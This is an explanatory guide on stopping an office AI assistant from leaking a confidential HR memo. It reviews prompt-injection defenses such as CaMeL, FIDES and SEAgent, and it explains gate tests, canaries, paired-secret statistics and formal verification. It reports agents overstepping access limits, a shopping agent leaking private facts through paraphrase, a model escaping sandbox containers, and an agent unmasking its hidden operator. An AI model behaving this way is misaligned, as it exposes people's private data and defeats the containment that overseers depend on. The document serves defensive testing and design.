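Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program, but it never sees the data that the program fetches. A second model reads the data and has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. (CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities,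 but they are labels in the sense used here.)

For the forced door, the planning model might write a program with four steps:

1. Fetch the last hour of door events.
2. Search the documents for "back door".
3. Have the second model explain the alarm from both results.
4. Send the explanation to the guard.

If the search returns the memo, the explanation gets the "investigations" label and the software refuses step 4. But the memo has not entered the planning model's context. If the program had also included a step that sent the guard the door events themselves, the software would have allowed that message.

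The labels are CaMeL's main addition to a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. In the older design, text planted in a file could make the second model return the wrong email address, and the program would send a document there. CaMeL's software labels the address as coming from an untrusted file and can block its use or ask the user.

The design also improves privacy. The second model's task is easier, so a small model on the office's own computer could do it. The company running the planning model would then receive the request but not the files.

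A drawback is that the planning model has to decide what to do before the system has read anything. People must also write the policies and keep them current. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies makes him nervous.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL raises a value's label when the program changes that value, but if a secret determines whether a step runs, skipping the step also reveals information that the labels don't record. CaMeL also doesn't track the software that restarts a blocked program, so the pattern of blocked attempts can gradually leak a secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design treats the user's initial request as trusted.

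### Hidden variables and one-word answers

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model keep making decisions as results arrive. Its harness tracks the context's label. When a tool returns a result with a more restrictive label, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also open the variable, which raises the context's label and limits what the agent may do next.

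A third choice is to ask a limited question. Suppose HR has restricted the office's visitor file because it includes a law firm's name, and the assistant is checking whether a visitor could have caused the alarm. The planning model has a separate model, which has no tools, check whether the file lists anyone due between 2 and 3 a.m. The planning model specifies a yes-or-no answer, and the software prevents the separate model from producing anything else. The answer's two-part label records that it came from a restricted file and that it is only a yes or no. The office could then write a policy that lets such answers through, so that the assistant can tell the guard that no visitor was due.

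A yes-or-no answer reveals at most 1 bit on average, but a single answer can reveal the whole secret. Suppose the planning model asks whether the memo is about the holder of badge 17, and each of the 40 staff is equally likely to be its subject. The answer reveals about 0.17 bits on average because it is nearly always "no", but a "yes" identifies the employee. The office therefore has to control which questions the planning model may ask, and how many, as well as the size of the answers.

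Garby and colleagues criticize this route because no one can tell from a record of the run whether an answer that got through was a harmless release or a leak. FIDES also doesn't track what the agent's choice of action reveals. If the assistant phones HR only when the answer is "yes", anyone who sees the call can tell that the answer was "yes". Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because full non-interference would essentially forbid the agent, once it had read a secret, from doing anything an outsider could see.

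*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes the more serious criticism that FIDES leaves enforcement to its model. This conflicts with Costa and colleagues' own description, in which the harness checks the labels before every tool call.

### Rules that the agent cannot change

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that users and programs can't override, whereas on many office systems a file's owner can share it. The classic version, the Bell–LaPadula model, has two rules, which *Parallax* (2026) summarizes as "no read up, no write down". A program may not read data above its clearance or write restricted data to a place with a less restrictive label. An assistant working for the head of HR could read the memo but could not then write to the guards' incident log.

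Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, adapted this approach to agents in SEAgent. They gave fixed labels to tools, agents and document databases. As the agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has passed among these components and checks it against a list of forbidden paths. One rule blocks the email tool once the agent has read highly sensitive personal data, no matter how many steps come between. The office could write a similar rule for messages to the guard after a personnel search.

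Labeling a tool is easier than labeling every document, but less precise. If one search tool returns the maintenance log and the memo, both get the same label, so the office would need a separate tool for personnel files. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, the kind of default that Saltzer and Schroeder advised against.

SEAgent limits label creep by clearing both the agent's context and the graph after each request. It then restores only the earlier items that the next request needs, along with their history. Ji and colleagues explain that if SEAgent kept only the graph, it would block later work unrelated to the restricted text, and if it kept only the context, the text could keep influencing the agent with no record of where it came from. The building assistant could likewise start a new conversation at the "building staff" label after each alarm.

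### Security and completed tasks

The table shows results on AgentDojo. The first three rows come from Costa and colleagues, who used GPT-4o and left out attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. The completion rates in those rows are averages over four settings. The CaMeL row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted the published software to run the full benchmark. The last row comes from Ji and colleagues.

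| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Same agent with labels and checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 50% |
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| SEAgent | 0% (39.1% without protection) | Not reported |

These rows can't be ranked fairly, because the researchers used different software and not always the same model. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on another benchmark, API-Bank. On tasks needing one tool, SEAgent made 74.7% of the calls correctly, compared with 70.3% for an unprotected agent. On tasks needing two tools, it did worse (71.3% against 79.3%).

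The zeros also depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every kind of field that contains an attack in the benchmark. The office has no list of where attacks could appear, and if someone saves the memo with the floor plans, the memo may get their label.

Later tests confirm that CaMeL is secure, but also that it is slow and fails many ordinary tasks. It completed fewer than a third of them in the *SecureClaw* test, although Willison quotes its developers' claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives a similar completion rate (31.0%) and an average of 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 seconds for its own system. Both papers promote rival systems, and adapting the software may have lowered CaMeL's score. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent,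 which always enforces its labels, did about as well as CaMeL did without those checks, and attacks on it succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. They also wrote machine-checked proofs that their labels propagate correctly.

A Microsoft group that includes most of FIDES's original developers later tested it with a newer model, o3-mini (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). FIDES completed 50.1% of the tasks without needing human approval. A version that told the planning model about the labels and policies completed 59.1%, because the model could avoid steps that the harness would block. Better models also seem to handle hidden variables better. In the original study, replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. None of these models is current, so FIDES may reduce task completion less today.

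The building assistant's job may be harder than average for these designs, because hidden variables work best when the agent can plan its steps in advance. Costa and colleagues judged that the agent needed to see what it had fetched before deciding what to do in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in 44% of its banking tasks. An instruction to "explain anything unusual" is more like the banking tasks, since the assistant has to see what is unusual before it can decide what to check next.

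### Who may release restricted information?

Some restricted information has to be shared. The fire service needs to know which tenant can't use the stairs, and the head of HR may want the guard to stop equipment leaving by the back door. Label rules alone would block both messages, so someone has to replace the label with a less restrictive one. Computer scientists call this deliberate release declassification.

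The head of HR should decide whether to release the memo. The facilities manager can open the folder, but only to run backups. The guard can't judge a release, because he would have to see the text to know what he was approving. An assistant that asks whoever is using it for permission would therefore ask the wrong person on most nights.

The model may propose releasing information but shouldn't approve the release. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), trusted code checks each value before releasing it, and a release for one field can't authorize another. The released value is narrow, such as a file path, a time interval or a choice from a short list. This design is meant to stop untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions, but the same kind of release would also suit secrets. For example, the head of HR could approve a single yes-or-no field,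 "Stop equipment leaving by the back door tonight", for the guard only.

Deliberate release is the weakest point of the scheme because it relies on the judgement that the labels were meant to replace. Software can prove that a label reached every sentence the memo may have influenced, but not that the head of HR was right to remove it. She also can't undo a mistaken release once the guard has read the text.

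Label creep makes this worse by producing many release requests, most of them for harmless text. The head of HR may tire of these requests, as people tire of permission prompts. Broader approvals reduce the interruptions, but each one covers more. Kolluri and colleagues let a user approve a whole email as trustworthy instead of approving ten actions based on it. They don't offer an equivalent for secrets, preferring to ask about each message, because whether private information should be shared depends too much on the situation. SEAgent, by contrast, offers an "always allow" button that creates a permanent exception for the approved path.

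Some FIDES policies let the assistant send a message to someone who isn't cleared for it, without asking anyone, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues reason that such a message can be assumed to be intentional. That makes sense as a defense against attackers, but it doesn't address the office's main worry, that the assistant will share the memo by mistake. The office should also require that the recipient is cleared, which FIDES supports.

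A model could screen the requests. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* gives a checker the outgoing message and every restricted record that may have influenced it, so the checker can look for paraphrases and hints. The checker replies only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", since an explanation might leak the secret. But its verdict is still a model's judgement, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists safe automatic release as an unsolved problem. In an office of 40 people, the head of HR could instead approve a few fixed messages in advance for the guard and the fire service, and hold every other request until she can read it.

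## How are access limits tested?

Suppose the building assistant works for a month and nothing from the memo appears in its reports. The model may never have requested the memo, it may have requested it every night and the gate refused, or it may have read the memo and left it out. The reports look the same in all three cases, even though the office's risk for the next month differs.

### Two separate tests

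In a behavior test, testers give the real model a task, leave it a way to reach a restricted file, and count how often it uses it. The benchmarks of overstepping agents used this method. A gate test checks whether requests for the file fail, regardless of why the model makes them.

The office needs both a behavior test and a gate test. If the model never requests the memo during a behavior test, the test hasn't checked the gate, and the office doesn't know what will happen when next year's model does request it. A gate test doesn't show how the assistant uses the files it may open.

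A behavior test has to examine the log as well as the answer. *SINGED* (2026) considers two runs that receive the same request and return the same correct output, although one of them took a forbidden step. It proves that a judge who sees only the request and the output can do no better than guess which run took that step.

Small details of the setup can also change the result. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran one agent twice on 400 prompt injection cases, changing only a random seed that affected the order in which the agent saw its tools. The verdict changed in 59 cases, but many of these changes cancelled out, so the overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most five percentage points. The office should therefore shuffle the order of tools and search results between runs.

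The office also has to check that the assistant does its job, since an assistant that does nothing never oversteps its limits. In one of Bounite and Iklassov's comparisons, 69% of the attacks that a defense appeared to stop had ended without the agent calling any tool. A simulated night should count as a pass only if the assistant stayed in scope and explained the alarm.

### Requesting everything

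To test the gate, the office can replace the model with a short program that requests every file through the same harness and in the same format. This also tests access to files that a model would not request because they don't look useful for its task.

The number of cases is easy to work out. With 4 roles (the rows of the access matrix), 200 documents and 3 operations (read, write and delete), there are

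4 × 200 × 3 = 2,400 cases.

The program repeats each case for every route to the file. It requests the file directly, searches for a phrase that appears only in that file, looks in last night's backup, and checks the logs for the file's text. With four routes, there are 9,600 cases. The program should try even combinations that make no sense, such as deleting a file through the search tool, and expect a refusal. At ten requests a second, the whole test takes 16 minutes.

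The expected answers should come from the access matrix that the facilities manager and the head of HR approved. If the program took them from the gate's own rules, it would count a wrong rule as correct. The office also needs separate test cases for requests that the guard makes through the assistant, because the confused deputy problem affects those requests.

Testing requests that should succeed is as important as testing requests that should fail. If the file server is switched off, every request for the memo fails, even if the gate is broken. Bounite and Iklassov found the same problem in an agent benchmark that reported a 0% attack rate for runs in which the model's server had rejected every request. The program should therefore confirm that the assistant can still open the maintenance log, and mark a case as inconclusive if the system crashes.

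Each yes-or-no condition in the access rules doubles the number of cases to test. For example, one rule opens mobility records during a fire alarm, so every case must be tested with the alarm on and off, which raises the total from 9,600 to 19,200. Ten such conditions would raise it to about 9.8 million (9,600 × 2^10), which would take more than eleven days to test.

A permission may work correctly during an alarm but fail to end when the alarm does, so the program should try the same request before, during and after the alarm. It should also try the request after HR removes someone's access but before the search index updates at 3 a.m.

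Even a complete run tests only the routes that someone listed. If the manager's reports folder also copies files from her home computer and nobody listed that route, none of the 9,600 cases will test it.

### Planted markers

A canary is a unique string that the office plants in a restricted file and then searches for everywhere else. It can help find leaks through routes that nobody listed. A string of 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 18 billion billion possible values, so it almost certainly won't appear anywhere by accident. If each file has its own string, a match also identifies the source file.

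The string's location shows how far the file's text got. If the string is in the model's input, the assistant opened the file. If it is in a reply, the assistant displayed text from the file. If it is in a log, anyone who can read the log can read at least part of the file.

A canary can also be an entire decoy. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with formalizing these decoys, which he called honeytokens, as fake accounts, files, database records and login details. The office could add a memo about an invented employee to the investigations folder. Nobody has a reason to open it, so any logged access is worth checking, and the decoy can still detect access after the assistant goes into service.

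Some commercial decoys send an alert over the network when someone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that these alerts fail when a service strips out active content, as services that feed documents to language models typically do. Copying or extracting the plain text also usually removes invisible marks that depend on a file's formatting. An ordinary line of visible text is safer for the memo.

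The office should also put a string in every passage of the memo. If the search index holds the memo as 12 passages and only the first contains a string, a search can return any of the other 11 without the test detecting it.

Like the output filter, a canary search misses anything the assistant reveals in other words. It also wouldn't find the two sentences that the guard copied into his log before the test began. Checking each message separately can also miss a secret that leaks a little at a time. According to *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which deals with agents that hold passwords and keys, research on common defenses hasn't directly studied this kind of slow leak. A search that finds no canary is therefore only weak evidence that the file stayed secret, although finding one is strong evidence of a failure.

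### Two versions of the same memo

A paired-secret test checks for any effect of the memo, whatever the wording. The office prepares two versions of the memo that differ only in the secret, such as whether it is about the holder of badge 17 or badge 23. The office then gives the assistant the same task with each version and compares everything the guard can see. Non-interference requires that anything the guard might see be equally likely with either version.

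He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, used this test on shopping agents. Each agent knew private facts about its user that the purchase did not require, such as the collapse of a pension fund. A second model saw only what the merchant would see and had to say which of two sets of private facts the user had. The researchers measured its success as

advantage = |2q − 1|,

where q is the share of correct guesses. Guessing at random gives 0, and always being right gives 1.

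The observer's advantage was 0.56 for an agent running Qwen3-8B, meaning the observer was right 78% of the time. The advantage was 0.62 with a prompt about privacy. Even in runs where a separate judge found no mention of the private facts, it was 0.23 with the ordinary prompt and 0.29 with the privacy prompt. The agent had replaced the facts with general phrases. For instance, it told the store that its customer had financial difficulties.

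He and colleagues also trained the agent to avoid mentioning the facts. Mentions fell to 2% within 16 training steps, but the advantage stayed between 0.31 and 0.88. It reached zero only when the agent stopped answering the store's assistant. An office could be similarly misled if it adjusted its assistant until the canaries stopped appearing.

#### Why one pair is not enough

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so two different replies don't show that the memo caused the difference. The tester has to compare how often each outcome occurs under each condition. Counting how many pairs of runs disagree isn't enough. Bounite and Iklassov give the example of an outcome that occurs in 50% of runs under one condition and 60% under another. Two runs from different conditions disagree half the time, the same rate as two runs from the first condition.

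For the assistant, the comparison could go like this:

1. Run the task k times with each version of the memo, in random order.
2. Record one feature of each run, such as whether the assistant advised against giving an employee a weekend badge.
3. Calculate d, the difference between the two versions in how often this happened.
4. Mix up the labels "A" and "B" among the runs at random, recalculate d, and repeat this thousands of times.
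5. See how often the mixed-up labels give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the assistant advises against the badge in 4 of 20 runs with version A of the memo and 2 of 20 with version B. Randomly relabeling the runs would produce a gap at least that large about two thirds of the time, so the test doesn't show that the memo affects the advice. If the counts are 40 and 20 out of 200, the percentages are the same, but random relabeling would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time, so the memo is almost certainly affecting the advice.

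A small difference doesn't prove that the memo has no effect, since the test may have been too short to detect one. To support a claim of no effect, the office has to choose in advance the largest difference it would accept and show that the real difference is smaller. *Illusion* (2026) does this to check that a defensive change to a group of agents leaves their replies essentially the same. It compares many runs with and without the change, uses shuffled labels to estimate how much difference chance produces, and tests the result against a margin fixed beforehand.

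This test takes many runs, especially when the margin, the largest difference allowed between the two versions, is small. Suppose the assistant advises against the badge in 10% of runs with either version, and the office wants an 80% chance of passing at the usual 5% error level. It needs about 620 runs of each version for a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 15,400 for a margin of 1 point. If a run takes five minutes, the larger test takes 107 days on one machine.

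Rare leaks are especially hard to find. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested a method for checking whether a company secretly answers some requests with a cheaper version of a model. When only 20% of the replies came from the cheaper version, the method raised the alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would have if none of them had.

The office also has to choose which secrets to compare. A test comparing badges 17 and 23 could miss a reply that changes only when the memo is about the head of security. Comparing one employee with each of the other 39 takes 39 tests, and at the 5% level about two would raise a false alarm even if nothing leaked.

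A shorter test works for a system that should never open the memo. The office can send the same scripted requests to the server with version A and then with version B. The script makes no random choices, so if the server is equally predictable, any difference in the responses points to a leak, and no statistics are needed. This test can expose a changed file size, a different order of search results or an error message that depends on the file. The office then needs the long test only when the model may read the memo, such as when it drafts the report for the head of HR.

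### What a clean record is worth

If the assistant completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate may still be above zero. Let p be the chance of failure in each run. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

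The shortcut is 3/n, known as the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

A system that handles 10,000 requests a day could therefore pass this test and still fail up to 100 times a day. That is the highest plausible number given the test record, and the real number could be zero. The office would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to lower that maximum to one a day.

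The limit also holds only if the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the office's log check catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 2%.

The office also cannot get the equivalent of 300 independent runs by repeating a few tasks. Agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as the overstepping benchmarks showed. If each task either always fails or never does, running 10 tasks 30 times each gives no more information than running each once. If none of the 10 fails, the 95% upper limit on the share of tasks that fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

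#### When testers adapt

Suppose the assistant fails on run 120. The office adds a line to its instructions and restarts the count, and repeats this after each failure until the assistant completes 300 clean runs in a row. If none of the changes helps and the true failure rate stays at 1%, each attempt has about a 5% chance of reaching 300 clean runs. Over 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The record of the final 300 runs looks the same as one from a system that passed on its first attempt.

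Checking results during testing causes a related problem, because the tester can stop when the results happen to look good. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks the results and whenever testing stops. It leaves out known kinds of failure, on the assumption that the developer can fix or plan for them. The basic method requires independent test tasks from the same mix that the system will meet in use, but an extension allows a different mix if the developer knows how it differs.

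Random testing puts no limit on how often someone looking for a weakness could get past the gate. If one request in a million gets through, 300 random requests will almost certainly miss it, but someone who finds that request can use it every time.

#### When conditions change

A clean test record applies to the model, harness, documents and permissions that the office tested. It may not hold after any of these is updated, or for a longer task even if nothing else changes.

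Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tasks that require several steps in a fixed order. In their hypothetical example, an evaluator starts the agent ten times at each of four steps, and it fails every time. At 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of completing the whole task in real use then stays at or below 1% for 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

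An assistant that saves notes from one night to the next is more like the agent that keeps its progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that, whatever happened before a step, the agent is never more likely to succeed at it in real use than in the test. Their test doesn't check this.

### What a proof adds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software follows a precise specification in every case the specification covers. The proof can cover the millions of combinations that the scripted requests can't reach, and it holds no matter how cleverly someone chooses requests.

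#### A verified policy language

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules. Its gate allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers wrote a simplified model of the gate and proved several properties of the model, including that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides any "permit" rule, that a request matching no "permit" rule is always denied, and that the order of the rules never affects the decision.

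These proofs apply to the model, which has about 1,700 lines of code, while the software that customers run has about 15,700. No proof shows that the two agree, so the developers test this by giving both millions of random combinations of rules, data and requests and comparing the answers. Work on the proofs uncovered 4 bugs, and random testing found another 21.

Cedar can also compare two versions of an office's own rules. It translates them into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If no such request exists, the versions are equivalent. *Cedar* (2024) suggests using this to confirm that tidying up a policy doesn't change anyone's access. The office could also compare its current rules with a version that adds a rule forbidding the assistant to access any file in the investigations folder. If the two are equivalent, the current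 rules already deny the assistant access to every file there, under every combination of conditions.

The rules themselves still need checking because Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error while the gate is evaluating it. If someone misspells a field name in a "forbid" rule, the gate may skip that rule, and a broad "permit" rule could then let the request through. Cedar includes a validator that catches such mistakes, but the office has to run it.

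#### A verified kernel

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with proofs that its code does exactly what its specification describes. For some configurations, the proofs also show that one program can't change another's data, or learn information from it, without authorization. The seL4 project reports no such defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the developers completed the main proof in 2009.

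seL4's proofs establish more than any amount of testing could, but they depend on assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must work correctly, as must about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the system. Devices that can write directly to memory must also do so correctly. The secrecy proof doesn't cover timing, so one program might still get information from how long another takes.

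The developers still test the parts that the proofs leave out, and have found small defects in them over the years. Setup matters too, because the guarantee that one program can't alter another's data fails if someone has given the first program write access to that data.

Neither proof covers the harness, the search index's copies of files, or what people put into a sandbox. Because the proofs cover the gate, the office can spend its testing time on these other parts.

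### What the official guidance covers

There doesn't appear to be an official procedure for testing whether an agent can reach a particular restricted file, but government bodies have published guidance on parts of the problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted AI 800-2, a document on running automated benchmarks of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary. A companion report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that, according to ExecutiveGov, can measure the uncertainty in a benchmark result more precisely when evaluators specify the models correctly. These documents are more useful for the behavior test than for the gate test.

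NIST is also adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes planned sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. These are closer to what the office needs because they cover the protections around a model. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

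Another NIST program tests models on data their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that one of its areas is public safety video. A good score there would suggest that a model can monitor a building well, but not that it will avoid reading the memo.

The UK AI Security Institute has worked more directly on containment. In August 2025, it released a toolkit for evaluating agents inside sandboxes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could break out of enough of the flawed containers in the paper's public benchmark to saturate it.

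An agent can also learn hidden information without leaving its sandbox. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent that identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite measures meant to hide this. The office should check what the assistant can infer from account names and settings as well as from files.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document available from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover agent evaluations or adversarial testing. For agent tests, it refers readers to other sources, including AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

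### A test plan for the building assistant

The office should use a copy of its server for these tests, with invented investigations in place of the real ones. Otherwise, a failed test would expose the restricted memo.

| Test | Claim it supports | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Send all 9,600 scripted requests | The gate matches the approved access matrix on the four listed routes | No other route leads to the memo |
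| Compare the rules with a version that forbids the folder | The rules deny the assistant every file in the folder | No copy of the memo is outside the folder |
| Search for canaries in inputs, replies, logs and indexes | No marked passage reached the places searched | Nobody learned the content in other words |
| Send the scripted requests with two versions of the memo | These responses don't depend on the secret that changed | Door events don't reveal the investigation |
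| Give the model many different alarms, with a tempting route to the memo | This model, in this harness, rarely oversteps in similar situations | The next model will do the same |
| Run the real model repeatedly with two versions, where it may read the memo | The measured difference in replies is within the chosen margin | Other secrets or other features of the reply don't leak |
| Simulate 300 different nights without a failure | The failure rate on similar nights is probably below about 1% | The failure rate is zero, or will stay low after a change |

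The scripted requests and the canary search take little effort, so the office can run them every night after the search index updates. It should repeat the behavior test and the simulated nights whenever it changes the model, the harness or the tools. The long paired test is probably worth running only if the same assistant serves both HR and the guards. Giving HR a separate assistant, with no shared memory, would remove most of the need for that test.

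Before each test, the office should also decide what counts as a failure and how many runs it will do. It should keep the results of every attempt. If the assistant fails on night 120, it should record that failure and the change that followed, even if the next 300 nights have no failures.
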